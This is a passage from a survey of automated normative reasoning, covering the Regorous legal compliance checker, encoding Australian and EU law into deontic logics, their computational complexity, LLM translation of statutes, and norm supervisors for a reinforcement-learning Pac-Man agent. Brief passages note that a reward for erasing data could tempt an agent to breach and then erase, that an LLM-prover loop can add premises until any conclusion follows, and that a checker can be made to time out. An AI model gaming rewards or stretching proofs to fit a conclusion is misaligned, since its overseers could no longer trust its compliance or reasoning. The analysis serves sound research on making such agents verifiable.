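The verdicts are only as accurate as the annotations. As with compensation chains, a missing entry counts against the company. If the analyst forgot to record that collecting makes "stored" true, Regorous would report that the company failed to keep its data. Such false alarms are at least visible, but if the analyst marked the analysis without consent as lawful, the tool would miss the breach.

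Other compliance checkers express obligations with the temporal operators "always" and "eventually", much as the properties checked by AJPF do. Governatori objects that this leaves no operator for permission. If "always" stands for a maintenance obligation, its counterpart "eventually" should stand for a permission, but these tools already use it for achievement obligations. Temporal operators alone also don't express that a penalty makes up for a violation.

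### The telecommunications trial

Governatori's group tested Regorous on the 2012 edition of the telecommunications code in May and June of that year, before the code took effect in September. The timing mattered because operators would have to attest to their compliance every year from April 2013. The researchers manually translated the section on complaints, which has about 100 clauses. The code defines about 120 terms.

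The result was 176 rules, 33 of which only define terms, with 223 atomic propositions. The rules contain 90 different achievement obligations, 11 maintenance obligations and 5 punctual ones. The superiority relation has only seven entries. Formalizing this text therefore relied far more on classifying obligations by timing than on ranking conflicting rules.

A company subject to the code took part but had no formal process models. The researchers drew them with its staff, who knew the code but had never used such models. Regorous found several areas where existing practice would break the new code. The company already knew about some of these, but others were new to its business analysts, who accepted them as real problems. The team then revised the processes and designed the new ones the code required.

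This produced six annotated models. Regorous checked five of them in seconds. The largest, with 41 tasks and 12 decision points, took about 40 seconds on a laptop.

The trial is better evidence of practical use than most work on deontic reasoners offers, because the law was real and the findings led a company to change its procedures. But Governatori doesn't report how many violations the tool found, how many were false alarms, or whether a lawyer reading the same procedures would have found them too. Some of the findings may also have come from drawing the models, because staff who write down a procedure for the first time often notice its gaps.

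### From trials to government services

It is unclear whether the trial led to a commercial product. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, offers Regorous to registered users under an evaluation licence, according to its undated web page *Business Process Compliance*. Neither that page nor Governatori's article names a company that uses Regorous in its daily operations.

The group's attention moved from checking companies' processes to encoding the law itself. In an interview with Australian Security Magazine (2017), Adrian Turner of Data61, the CSIRO unit that had absorbed the Regorous team, described an open database of logic rules on which anyone could build compliance software. Computerworld's *Regulation as a platform* (2017) lists the government pilots under way at the time:

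- With the tax office, Data61 had launched PermitMe, a "concierge" tool for new businesses.
- It was working with the financial intelligence agency AUSTRAC and the Department of Finance.
- It had a two-year project to encode parts of the National Construction Code.

Leif Hanlen of Data61 estimated that 50 to 60 percent of legislation can be made prescriptive enough to encode. Software suggested the logic and flagged passages such as "reasonable person" tests. Researchers and regulators then reviewed the suggestions together.

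A later project encoded most of the federal law on spent convictions, which lets people withhold certain old convictions. The problem is large, since the national police checking service processed 5.29 million checks in 2017–18. In Governatori's test case, a person with two convictions for insider trading in 1998 applies to become a consultant to the Australian Federal Police. The task is to determine whether this person is exempt from disclosing the charges.

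The law excludes some situations from its protection, including a law enforcement agency's assessment of consultants. The Turnip rule for this exclusion creates a duty to disclose and overrides a rule that grants an exemption, so under the printed rules the applicant must disclose the charges. This conclusion is stronger than the word "exclusion" suggests, because removing an exemption only restores whatever duty existed before. An encoding that only removed the exemption would leave open whether applicants must volunteer the information or just answer truthfully when asked.

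Encoded legislation has since become a regular government service. GovCMS, a website platform for Australian government agencies, ran a 12-month pilot with 12 agencies and 14 projects, including entitlement calculators and compliance checkers, and now offers the capability in production. This shows demand for machine-readable rules, but not for any particular logic. New South Wales, for instance, encoded its Community Gaming Regulation 2020 on a platform based on a different engine, OpenFisca, according to iTnews' *NSW govt makes its first regulation machine-readable*. CSIRO continues to work on compliance through its project *Automating Compliance in Australian Agrifood*, which combines digitized regulations with automated checks for food exporters.

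The clearest current use of defeasible deontic logic itself is in research. Examples include the new engines and *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026), which uses the logic to write "robot laws" for a planning system.

### Covid rules and a refused treatment

Louise Dennis, who also model checks agent programs, and Cristina Perea del Olmo tried the approach on ethical questions. They added an "ought" operator to an existing defeasible logic and implemented the extended logic in Prolog.

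Their simpler case covers Covid-19 guidance. Under its rules, everyone ought to get vaccinated and wear a mask, and unvaccinated people ought to stay away from work and the pub. Exceptions apply to people with a medical reason not to be vaccinated, people exempt from masks, and key workers. Ms. C. and Ms. L. are both unvaccinated, but Ms. C. is a key worker with a medical reason. The program concludes that Ms. C. ought to wear a mask and avoid the pub, and that Ms. L. ought to do both and also get vaccinated and stay away from work. Dennis and Perea del Olmo value separating rules from exceptions because they could add each exception without rewriting the rule it limits.

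The other case concerns Mrs. A., an 88-year-old with severe anemia who may be bleeding internally and could die without treatment. Anemia can impair judgment, so the rules treat her as unfit to decide unless she has a living will.

| What the doctor knows | What the program says the doctor ought to do |
|---|---|
| She is anemic | Obtain consent, examine her, treat her, consult her next of kin |
| She has also refused treatment | The same |
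| She has refused and has a living will | Nothing |

The second verdict does not follow from the printed proof conditions. Her refusal is entered as a fact, and a defeasible rule cannot override a fact, so the refusal still blocks the duty to treat her and the duties that depend on that one, which are to examine her and obtain consent. Only the duty to consult her next of kin remains, which seems more sensible than treating her over her objection. Either the program departs from the definition or the refusal was entered in some other way.

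The third verdict is weaker than it should be. The rule about refusal is a defeater, so it cancels the duty to treat Mrs. A. without forbidding the treatment. If a hospital used the program to block only forbidden actions, the program would not stop a doctor from treating a patient who had validly refused. Replacing the defeater with an ordinary defeasible rule would produce the missing prohibition.

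Dennis and Perea del Olmo discuss two further problems. The program lists "obtain consent" and "examine" together but does not represent that consent comes first or that the examination depends on it. It also cannot reason from ends to means. Suppose a government ought to enable international travel, and vaccine passports would enable it. The program does not conclude that the government ought to introduce them. Dennis and Perea del Olmo suggest that the logic should allow such inferences. As they state it, the inference would make every sufficient means obligatory, so a government would also have a duty to abolish all border checks if that enabled travel.

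### Whose reading of the law?

Lawyers have a more basic objection to all these projects, which is that legal text needs interpretation before anyone can write a rule. The engine therefore applies the coder's opinion of the law and makes it look like the law itself. Australia's "robodebt" system did not use this logic, but it shows how much harm legal errors in an automated system can do. Its errors led the government to claim hundreds of thousands of false welfare debts, and a class action ended in a settlement worth more than A$1.8 billion.

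Witt and colleagues measured how much interpretations differ. Three legally trained coders independently translated parts of Australia's Copyright Act into Turnip. In the second week, the coders agreed on a shared list of terms before encoding different sections. The researchers compared the encodings as submitted, then again after tidying up names and notation.

| Average similarity between two coders | Week 1 | Week 2, with agreed terms |
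|---|---|---|
| Terms, as submitted | 4% | 58% |
| Terms, after tidying | 40% | 85% |
| Rules, as submitted | 0% | 1% |
| Rules, after tidying | 17% | 39% |

These figures overstate the legal disagreement because they measure differences in wording. One coder treated "research or study" as a single term and another split it into two, but either activity can qualify for the same copyright exception, so the difference will rarely change a verdict. Other differences do matter. Under the Act, anyone deciding whether a use is fair "shall" consider five factors. Two coders wrote these as obligations. The third wrote them as plain conclusions, so the engine would infer that the decision-maker had considered the factors and would never report a failure to do so.

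Defenders of encoding can reply that an engine makes such differences testable. When both versions run on a case where the decision-maker ignored the effect on the copyright owner's market, only one reports a breach. The data process can be tested the same way. Reading the duty to erase as compensation changes the verdict on exactly one of the four paths, so a lawyer knows which question to settle. With a statute on paper, two readers can disagree for years without finding a case where their readings lead to different verdicts.

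Encoding each reading of a statute and comparing the versions has limits. Somebody has to think of each reading, and ten clauses with two readings each give 1,024 versions. The comparison also doesn't show which version is correct. In Australia only the courts can settle that, and Witt and colleagues point out that courts rule on actual disputes and cannot advise coders in advance. They therefore describe an encoding as one subjective interpretation and recommend checking it against the statute's context, its purpose and decided cases.

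Agreeing on a rule does not always settle how it applies. For example, whether a news report gave "sufficient acknowledgment" of a work depends on the facts of each case. The coders marked such terms with an asterisk and a note that a person must decide, so the engine's answer depends on that person's judgment.

Language models offer a cheap second reading of a legal text. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, had several models, since superseded, translate part of the telecommunications code and compared the results with an expert's encoding. The best configurations fully reproduced 36 of the expert's 52 rules. Some mismatches arose because the expert had left something out. The code requires a supplier to explain its internal priorities both to customers who are unhappy with the timeframe and to customers who ask for urgent treatment.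 The expert had encoded only the first group, while some models included both. A compliance checker running the expert's rules would not have flagged a supplier that failed to explain its priorities to customers asking for urgent treatment.

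## How hard deontic reasoning is, and what limits its scale

Regorous checked a process with 41 tasks against telecommunications law in about 40 seconds, while the provers that Parent and Benzmüller used on the mere addition paradox timed out on models with more than seven worlds. Part of the difference comes from the logics. Computer scientists compare problems by worst-case complexity, which measures how the time or memory needed for the hardest input of a given size grows with that size. Going from 50 norms to 100 doubles the time if it grows in proportion to the number of norms, but multiplies it by about a quadrillion if every extra norm doubles it.

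Six levels matter for deontic reasoners:

- Linear time: the work grows in proportion to the input.
- NP: a proposed solution is quick to check, but finding one may mean trying exponentially many candidates.
- coNP: a counterexample is quick to check, but making sure that none exists may take an exponential search.
- Second level of the polynomial hierarchy: even checking a candidate requires a search of the NP or coNP kind.
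- PSPACE: the memory needed stays moderate, but the time may be exponential.
- Undecidable: no program gives the right answer for every input.

A problem is "complete" for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it. Nearly all researchers accept the conjecture that NP-complete problems have no fast method (P ≠ NP).

### Where each family falls

| Reasoner | Question | Worst case |
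|---|---|---|
| HOL, first-order modal logic, DCEC | Does the conclusion follow? | Undecidable |
| Standard deontic logic, propositional | Is the formula valid? | PSPACE-complete |
| System E, propositional | Is the formula valid? | coNP-complete |
| Answer-set program without variables | Does it have an answer set? | NP-complete, or second level if rule heads may contain "or" |
| Model checker for linear temporal logic | Does the property hold in every run? | PSPACE-complete |
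| Defeasible deontic logic, propositional | What follows from the rules? | Linear time |

First-order logic can describe how any computer program works. A reasoner that could determine whether any first-order formula is valid could therefore determine whether any program will eventually stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. So first-order logic is undecidable, as are HOL, first-order modal logic and DCEC, which all contain it. Given unlimited time, a complete prover will find a proof if one exists, but it may run forever if none does.

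*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke 2023) collects the main results for propositional modal logics. Richard Ladner proved in 1977 that validity is PSPACE-complete for K, which is standard deontic logic without axiom D, and for the stronger systems T and S4. His hardness proof covers every logic between K and S4, including standard deontic logic. Nested obligations can force a countermodel to contain exponentially many worlds, but a tableau prover such as KED can explore them one branch at a time, so it doesn't need exponential memory. The data rules contain no nested obligations. Without nesting, a countermodel needs only about one ideal world for each obligation that fails, and validity is coNP-complete.

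System E is easier to decide than standard deontic logic in the worst case, although it can express more about conditional duties. Obligations in E hold in every world or in none, so nesting them does not require new layers of worlds. A countermodel to a formula with n parts never needs more than roughly n² worlds. A larger countermodel can be reduced to this size by keeping a best world for each obligation that fails and adding copies of the other worlds needed to stop the wrong ones from counting as best. E allows these copies to be worse than every world, including themselves, so they never count as best. A program can guess a countermodel of this size and check it quickly.

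Checking a proposed answer set is fast if every rule has a single head, because the solver can rebuild the set rule by rule and compare. If heads may contain "or", the solver must also search for smaller sets and rule them all out. Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob proved in the 1990s that this raises the problem of finding an answer set to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. The encoding by Hatschka and colleagues does use "or", in rules such as "X is obligatory or X is not obligatory", but none of its atoms depend on each other in a circle, so finding an answer set remains an NP problem. Finding the answer set with the lowest penalty takes a series of such searches. These results assume a program without variables. A program with variables must first be grounded, which can make even a short program enormous.

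Reasoning in defeasible deontic logic is fast because the engine doesn't have to try out assumptions. When it proves a statement, it removes that statement from the conditions of the rules that need it and discards the rules that need its opposite. It processes each occurrence of a statement only once. Michael Maher proved in 2001 that the conclusions of a propositional defeasible theory can be computed in linear time, and Governatori and colleagues proved the same for their deontic version with permissions.

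Stenseke points out that defeasible deontic logic achieves linear time by limiting its rules to simple statements, their negations, and obligations or permissions about them. Suppose one rule requires companies that sell data to register, and another requires the same of companies that buy data. An inspector knows that a company does one or the other but not which. Input/output logic with reasoning by cases derives the company's duty to register, whereas defeasible deontic logic cannot even state that the company does one or the other.

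### Input/output logic and the cost of a breach

Sun and Robaldo's *On the Complexity of Input/Output Logic* shows that determining whether a set of norms and facts makes something obligatory is coNP-complete for three of the four basic procedures. The problem can't be easier than that, because with no norms the only outputs are logical truths, and testing whether a formula is a logical truth is already coNP-complete.

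The problem is no harder because the simplest procedure refutes a claimed duty with truth assignments that are quick to check. It uses one assignment for each norm that the facts do not trigger, plus one that makes all the triggered duties true and the claimed duty false.

The complexity of the procedure that reuses outputs as inputs, but does not reason by cases, was harder to determine. Sun and Robaldo's algorithm tests which norms the facts trigger, adds their outputs to the facts and repeats until nothing changes. With n norms, this can take about n² calls to a SAT solver, so they could show only that the problem lies between coNP and the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with such calls. Ciabattoni and Rozplokhas (2023), in *Streamlining Input/Output Logics with Sequent Calculi*, settled the question by translating the problem into a single propositional formula of moderate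 size. All four procedures are therefore coNP-complete.

Breaches make the problem harder. Constrained input/output logic uses the largest sets of norms whose output is consistent with the facts, and Sun and Robaldo proved that both the credulous and the cautious versions are complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. In the data case, checking the candidate set "if lawful, keep" and "if unlawful, erase" means confirming that its output is consistent with the breach and that adding "process lawfully" would make it inconsistent. Three norms have only eight subsets, but 20 norms have more than a million. Sun and Robaldo expect artificial moral agents to use these constrained versions, so the agents would face the harder problem.

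*A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (Steen, 2025) presents rio, a program that implements these procedures. Most earlier methods check whether one proposed duty holds, so an agent in a new situation would have to guess its duties and test them one by one, and might miss an important one. Rio instead returns a finite list of formulas from which all the agent's duties follow.

Steen applied rio to the German Federal Constitutional Court's refusal in 2020 to follow a European Court of Justice ruling on bond purchases. The model has nine norms, two of them identical as printed, and Steen gives no running times. The DAPRECO knowledge base, which extensively encodes the GDPR in a first-order version of input/output logic, is a much larger test case. Rio accepts only propositional input, so it cannot yet run this encoding.

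### One path is easy, all of them may not be

Even with a fast logic, a problem can take a long time to solve if it requires running the reasoner too many times. Regorous runs its rule engine on one task at a time, so checking a single path takes little computation. The number of paths depends on how the process is built. The table assumes that checking a path takes 10 milliseconds.

| Process | Paths | Time to check all |
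|---|---|---|
| 12 yes-or-no decisions, where "no" always ends the process | 13 | 0.13 seconds |
| 12 yes-or-no decisions in a row, all of which every case reaches | 4,096 | 41 seconds |
| 30 such decisions in a row | 1,073,741,824 | 124 days |
| Two teams doing five tasks each, in any interleaving | 252 | 2.5 seconds |
| Three teams doing five tasks each, in any interleaving | 756,756 | 2.1 hours |

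The largest process in the telecommunications trial had 12 decision points, so its checking time of 40 seconds would fit the second row, although Governatori does not give the number of paths. Adding 18 more decisions of the same kind would make the check infeasible.

Silvano Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Pierre Kelsen proved in 2015 that compliance checking is hard in general, even for a program that avoids going through the paths one by one. A simple case shows why: each decision in a process makes one fact true or false, and each regulation requires at least one of three things, such as "the company obtained consent, signed a contract, or did not share the data". Checking a given path against such regulations is easy, but finding a path that satisfies all of them is the same as solving 3-SAT, one of the standard NP-complete problems.

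Checking whether *every* path complies with the same regulations is easy, because breaking a regulation involves only three decisions and the program can examine each regulation separately. The check becomes hard when a duty arises only if a long list of such conditions holds, because the program then has to find out whether any path meets the whole list. The difficulty therefore depends on how the regulations interact as well as on the number of paths.

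### Are perfect moral machines impossible?

Stenseke asks how hard the problems posed by moral theories are, whatever logic a machine uses. A consequentialist agent that can perform or omit each of 10 actions has 1,024 plans to compare, and if it performs all 10 and their order matters, it has 3,628,800. It also has to predict the results of each plan, and even approximate probabilistic inference is NP-hard. An agent that follows rules faces the computational complexity of logical reasoning and has to anticipate what others will do. An agent that learns virtues from examples may face an intractable search for the pattern behind those examples. Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible and that designers should aim to make the best use of limited resources.

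This conclusion depends on a demanding idea of perfection, in which the machine always finds the exact optimum. Stenseke introduces the problem with a salad bar. Thirty ingredients allow 1,073,741,823 salads, so a diner who imagines one per second needs 34 years to find the best. The diner has to check every salad only if the value of a combination follows no pattern. If the values of the ingredients add up, the diner can take everything with a positive value and finish in one pass. If there is no pattern, just writing down the problem takes a billion entries. Moral problems probably fall between these two cases, since actions interact but not in a billion unrelated ways.

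Many moral rules also don't require finding the best plan. A robot that must not break a promise needs to check only its own next action, not every possible plan. Stenseke acknowledges that following rules is efficient.

Worst-case complexity results describe what happens as inputs grow, so they matter less for an agent whose inputs are bounded. Bremner and colleagues' governor, for example, compares only two or three tasks at a time. Many NP-complete problems are also easy in practice, which SAT solvers routinely exploit. Stenseke makes a similar point about program verification, where logics with very high worst-case complexity remain useful.

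Worst cases matter when an agent has a deadline, because it must still do something if the reasoner runs out of time. For instance, a timeout can turn a forbidden action into a permitted one under Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's conditions for double effect. Worst cases also matter when somebody else chooses the inputs. A company that wanted to hide a breach from an automated checker could write a procedure with enough branches to make the check time out.

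Stenseke also draws a lesson for philosophers, called the Moral Tractability Thesis: a theory meant to guide action should not require calculations that the agent can't carry out. A utilitarian can reply that the theory defines which acts are right but leaves open how to decide what to do. Stenseke discusses this reply and notes that an agent may do better by utilitarian standards if it follows some other theory. The reply defends utilitarianism, but anyone building a machine still needs a decision method that the machine can finish running.

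### What researchers have timed

Most published running times come from toy problems. The trolley simulations in DCEC involve three people and take about a second, and the checks on Ethan covered 54 states. The telecommunications trial, with 176 rules from a real code, is the main exception.

Hatschka and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons between families of reasoners. They used an answer-set solver to vet the moves of an agent playing Pac-Man, and compared it with an earlier system that used the defeasible-logic engine SPINdle for the same purpose.

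| Norms | SPINdle, average time | Answer-set solver, average time |
|---|---|---|
| Eat no ghosts | 10.1 s | 6.7 s |
| Do not eat the blue ghost | 9.8 s | 6.5 s |
| Three norms, one with an exception | Not tested | 6.7 s |

The engine for the linear-time logic was slower. On problems this small, the quality of the software and the way people write the norms can easily affect speed more than the theoretical difference does, which would show only on much larger rule sets. The three-norm version took about as long as the simpler ones, but a test of one to three norms is little evidence of how running time would change between 100 and 300.

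Reasoners have been tested even less with many time steps or individuals. The Pac-Man program looks one move ahead and deals with two ghosts. None of these experiments adds norms, people or time steps one at a time to measure how the running time grows, so they can't show how large a legal code or how crowded a street a given reasoner could handle.

### What it costs to encode the law

Someone has to write a reasoner's rules before it can run, and this work is slow. Horner and colleagues report that an experienced coder encodes only four to five pages of law per day, with "serious burnout concerns". They call the evidence anecdotal but add that a recent experiment confirmed the rate.

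This is feasible for a single statute. The GDPR fills 88 pages of the EU's Official Journal, so one coder would need about 18 to 22 working days, or less without the introductory recitals. But Witt and colleagues found that coders working independently produce quite different rules, so a careful project needs at least two or three people, plus time to resolve their differences. Three coders would need 53 to 66 person-days for the first draft alone. Later amendments and court decisions would require more work.

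Organizations can also end up interpreting a statute twice. French agencies have lawyers write a detailed specification of what a statute requires, and programmers then turn the specification into code, often without looking at the statute again. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021), a paper on a programming language for law, proposes that lawyers and programmers collaborate from the start. Lawyers would review the code but would not have to write it.

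Language models have made a first draft of the rules easy to produce. In the 2025 experiment by Horner and colleagues, the three set-ups that matched 36 of the expert's 52 rules differed in how much else they produced.

| Set-up | Rules generated | Without a full match | Expert rules missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, one passage at a time | 57 | 21 | 16 |
| o4-mini, all passages at once | 47 | 11 | 16 |
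| GPT-4o, after extra training on examples | 45 | 9 | 16 |

Some of the unmatched rules are correct, because a model may split one of the expert's rules into several or include something the expert left out. A reviewer still has to read them all and find out what is missing.

Other errors do not show up when a person reads the rules one at a time. The expert always used the term "resolvable15Days", but most models switched between names such as "resolveIn15Days" and "resolvedBy15Days", and a conclusion under one name can't trigger a rule that uses another. The models also wrote a rule that applies if the supplier has complied with certain other clauses, but their translation of those clauses never established compliance, so the rule could never take effect. The models did label every obligation, permission and prohibition correctly.

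Newer models narrow the gap in skill but still disagree. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine models formalize ten provisions of EU law, including the GDPR's right to erasure. Each formalization is a tree of conditions joined by "and", "or" and their negations, and it ends in a yes or no, such as whether the person has a right to erasure. The comparison works in three steps:

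1. A language model identifies which conditions in different trees express the same legal concept.
2. A SAT solver finds every combination of shared conditions for which two trees give different answers.
3. A language model turns selected combinations into short stories that a lawyer can judge.

Of the 360 pairs of trees, 304 shared enough structure for a useful comparison, and only about half of those were logically equivalent. Pairs that shared more structure did not disagree on noticeably fewer cases, so a reviewer can't judge how closely two encodings agree by how similar they look.

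Some disagreements came from mistakes. EU law on unfair contract terms gives a business the burden of proving that it negotiated a term individually with the customer. One model turned this rule of evidence into an extra condition, which made it harder for customers to show that a term was unfair. Other disagreements reflected real uncertainty. Eight models split evenly on whether the AI Act bans a system that sorts people by race for the police, and legal commentators also disagree about that clause.

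This suggests that the work of encoding could shift from writing rules to reviewing them. Vernie and Grabmair's method reduced the disagreements to 148 stories, about 15 per provision, which a lawyer can read far more easily than nine trees. Neither they nor Horner and colleagues timed the reviewers, so the time saved is unknown. Better models should make fewer mistakes like those in the unfair-terms example, but a lawyer will still have to choose between defensible readings. Comparing models also can't detect an error that they all share. In the unfair-terms example, the model that gave the wrong answer and one that gave the right answer had both misread another part of the same article.

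## Attaching a reasoner to a learning agent or a language model

To govern a learning agent or a language model, a reasoner needs an interface that turns what the system perceives and might do into facts, and then turns the reasoner's conclusion into a change in the system's behavior. The interface is necessary because the reasoner requires statements such as "the company has processed the data unlawfully", whereas a trained controller outputs numbers and a language model outputs text.

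Norms are also stated in more abstract terms than those used in a machine's software. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives the example of a car that must not proceed at a red light but may turn right there if this is safe. The car's software works with steering and distances, so it needs additional "constitutive" norms stating that turning right counts as proceeding and that coming within one meter of another object counts as unsafe. Without them, a reasoner would find no link between the rule and its exception.

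### A supervisor for Pac-Man

In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues attached the defeasible deontic engine SPINdle to a program that had learned to play Pac-Man by reinforcement, which means trying actions and receiving rewards. For each available action, the program estimates the total future reward, called the Q-value, and normally picks the action with the highest Q-value.

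Pac-Man moves through a maze with 97 food pellets and two ghosts, one blue and one orange. The player gains 10 points for each pellet and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses 1 point per time step and 500 for running into a ghost. But after Pac-Man eats one of two power pellets, the ghosts become "scared" and Pac-Man can eat them for 200 points each. A "vegan" norm forbids eating ghosts, which lowers the highest possible score from 2,170 to 1,370.

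The agent has five actions (north, south, east, west and stop), and none of them is called "eat". The supervisor therefore does the following before each move:

1. It turns positions into facts, for example that Pac-Man is at (2,3) and a scared ghost is at (2,4).
2. It generates rules about which ghosts each action could reach. Moving north would take Pac-Man to (2,4), so a ghost on that square or next to it is in range.
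3. It applies a rule for each direction, such as: if a scared ghost is in range to the north and eating ghosts is forbidden, then moving north is forbidden.
4. It removes every action that SPINdle proves to be forbidden.
5. The agent takes the remaining action with the highest Q-value.

The ghosts move at random, so the supervisor rules out any move that could reasonably lead to eating one. The supervisor needs only positions and actions as input. Applying the doctrine of double effect would also require the agent's intentions, which is why Govindarajulu and Bringsjord demand a gray box.

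Sometimes SPINdle concludes that every action is forbidden, such as when Pac-Man is trapped between two scared ghosts. To find the lesser evil, the supervisor assumes in turn that each action is obligatory, reruns the engine, and scores the action by subtracting the number of norms defeated from the number applied. The agent can therefore keep moving, unlike the robot Bringsjord and colleagues proposed in 2006, which stops when its prover reaches no conclusion. But the score gives every norm equal weight, so breaking one serious norm can score higher than breaking two trivial ones.

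### What happened in the games

Hatschka and colleagues put their answer-set program, which uses weak constraints to rank norms, in SPINdle's place. They tested the vegan norm, a "vegetarian" norm that protects only the blue ghost, and a more complicated "weak vegan" set:

- Never eat the blue ghost.
- Do not eat the orange ghost, unless Pac-Man has already eaten a ghost.
- After eating any ghost, stop for one move.

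The duty to the blue ghost outranks the other two, partly because stopping could let the blue ghost run into Pac-Man.

| Norms | Reasoner | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | SPINdle | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.023 | 0.020 |
| Vegan | Answer sets | 91.2% | 1,217 | 0.013 | 0.018 |
| Vegetarian | SPINdle | 94.0% | 1,414 | 0.010 | 0.790 |
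| Vegetarian | Answer sets | 90.6% | 1,366 | 0.001 | 0.788 |
| Weak vegan | Answer sets | 89.9% | 1,204 | 0.002 | 0.043 |

Both reasoners kept violations rare. Hatschka and colleagues mention an earlier agent that was trained to balance its score against compliance and ate about two ghosts per game when compliance had little weight.

The differences between the two reasoners are less clear. Over 1,000 games per version, the vegan agent ate about 43 ghosts with SPINdle and 31 with answer sets, a gap that chance could easily produce. In the vegetarian game, the agent ate about 10 blue ghosts with SPINdle and one with answer sets, which is harder to attribute to chance. But the answer-set agent also won fewer of those games, and Hatschka and colleagues think this is probably because it avoids eating ghosts even when that means losing. Each group wrote its own definition of a risky move, so the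 comparison tests the encodings as much as the reasoners.

Violations remain because both reasoners check only one move ahead. Pac-Man may step onto a power pellet just as a ghost arrives from the side, and he then scares and eats the ghost in the same move. The supervisor logs such events, and Neufeld and colleagues used the log to write extra norms for the vegetarian game. With these norms, the agent complied fully.

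In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022), the same group added permissions, a contrary-to-duty norm (a duty that arises from the breach of another), and norms that make it harder to win. They compared the supervisor with "shields", which block unsafe moves using rules in temporal logic. Designers compute a shield before the agent starts, while the supervisor reasons again at each step, so its norms can change during operation. They argue, as Governatori does, that temporal logic cannot properly express contrary-to-duty norms.

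### Building the norms into training

A filter that checks only the next move cannot steer an agent away from a trap five moves ahead, but training can. In her 2022 paper, Neufeld uses the prover SPINdle to train the agent. Whenever the agent tries an action, SPINdle checks whether the current facts and norms forbid it. If they do, the agent receives a punishment.

The learner keeps separate estimates of future game points and future punishments. Because the punishment estimate also covers later moves, the agent can learn to avoid positions that lead to violations. Neufeld tried two ways of combining the estimates: adding them with weights, and using points only to choose among the actions with the lowest estimated punishment. Both led to the same policy in a simplified Pac-Man game, where the norms required "benevolence" and the definition of benevolence implied the ban on eating ghosts.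 The size of the punishment made no difference. This is expected for the second method, since multiplying every punishment by ten leaves the order of the actions unchanged.

The supervisor can provide a proof to explain each refusal, and its users can replace a norm without changing the agent. A trained policy offers no such explanation and must be retrained when the norms change. Designers could combine the two methods by training the agent to avoid traps and using the supervisor to block any remaining violations.

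Simple punishments also don't suit every set of norms, so *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) adds violation counting to widen the range of norms an agent can learn. Another approach builds on the "restraining bolt", a science fiction idea that De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues turned into a training method in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (2018). The agent and the authority that restrains it each describe the world with their own features, so the authority can state its rules without knowing how the agent represents its surroundings.

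The original restraining bolt rewards compliance. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, penalize violations instead, and report success with contrary-to-duty norms, exceptions and obligations that involve time. In the data case, a company's agent that was rewarded for erasing unlawfully processed data could gain reward by processing data unlawfully and then erasing them. Using only penalties removes this incentive, because a breach never earns a reward.

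A designer can also call a reasoner after training. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes a way to check contrary-to-duty norms at this stage. The check forces the agent to break its primary duty, then tests whether the follow-up duty holds from that point on. In this framework, obligations come from the rewards. A high reward at a checkpoint creates a duty to reach it with a probability of at least 0.7, so if the designers reward the wrong thing, the agent becomes obligated to pursue it.

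### A prover that corrects a language model

Language models can already read rules in English, so the hard part is translating them into formulas that mean the same thing. In *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026) run a language model and Isabelle in a loop. The input is premises, a conclusion and an explanation of how the premises lead to the conclusion, all in English.

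1. The model translates all three into formulas and sketches a proof.
2. Isabelle checks the syntax and whether the premises are consistent.
3. Its provers try to derive the conclusion.
4. If they fail, the model sees the step that failed and revises the explanation. The loop allows up to three rounds of revision.

In one case, a patient severely confused by a fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. The premises are that one should respect autonomy and that promoting wellbeing is good, and the conclusion is that one ought to give the treatment. According to the explanation, a confused refusal does not express an autonomous decision. When a proof failed to get from this claim to a duty to treat, the model tried to add the missing step.

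Farjami and colleagues ran 103 cases, 47 of them built on patterns typical of bioethical reasoning, in first-order logic, standard deontic logic, and two conditional logics, system E and Carmo and Jones's logic. They used GPT-4o and an early DeepSeek model, both long superseded. GPT-4o with standard deontic logic did best, with valid explanations for 80 of the 103 cases (77.67%). Standard deontic logic also needed the fewest revisions. First-order logic was the slowest and produced fewer valid explanations overall, though it did best on commonsense reasoning. The models made more syntax errors in the conditional logics.

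This result is surprising because standard deontic logic derives a duty to kill from the GDPR data rules. However, the dataset covers classical logic, commonsense, default reasoning, modalities and bioethics, and doesn't focus on contrary-to-duty norms. Standard deontic logic may also have done better partly because its formulas are easy to write. The result therefore supports choosing a logic to suit the task, as Farjami and colleagues recommend, but it doesn't support using standard deontic logic for the GDPR.

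A bigger problem is that the loop may revise the explanation until the conclusion follows, much as Fuenmayor and Benzmüller looked for premises that would complete Gewirth's proof. A model could support the opposite conclusion about the feverish patient by adding the premise that every refusal is binding.

### What language models get wrong on their own

A prover would add little if language models already reasoned reliably about norms. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested five models from 2024 on 640 one-step inferences about duties and permissions. GPT-4o was right 84% of the time without examples and 97% when the prompt included one solved example of each inference pattern.

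The hardest valid pattern was one of the simplest, the inference from "obligatory" to "permitted". Most models did poorly on it, although they tended to accept the equivalent inference from "not permitted" to "not obligatory". Some of these errors are debatable. When asked whether "You must take care of your health" implies "You can choose to take care of your health", GPT-4o answered no because a duty leaves no choice, which is a sensible reading of the English.

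The models also tended to accept instances of Ross's paradox, such as the inference from "You must tell the truth" to "You must tell the truth or lie". Ozeki and colleagues marked this wrong because people find it unacceptable. Subject matter had a clearer effect. Without examples, GPT-4o scored 94% on problems that fit common sense and 72% on problems that contradict it, such as one stating that nobody is obliged to care for their children. Once a problem is written in formulas, its subject matter doesn't affect a prover's result.

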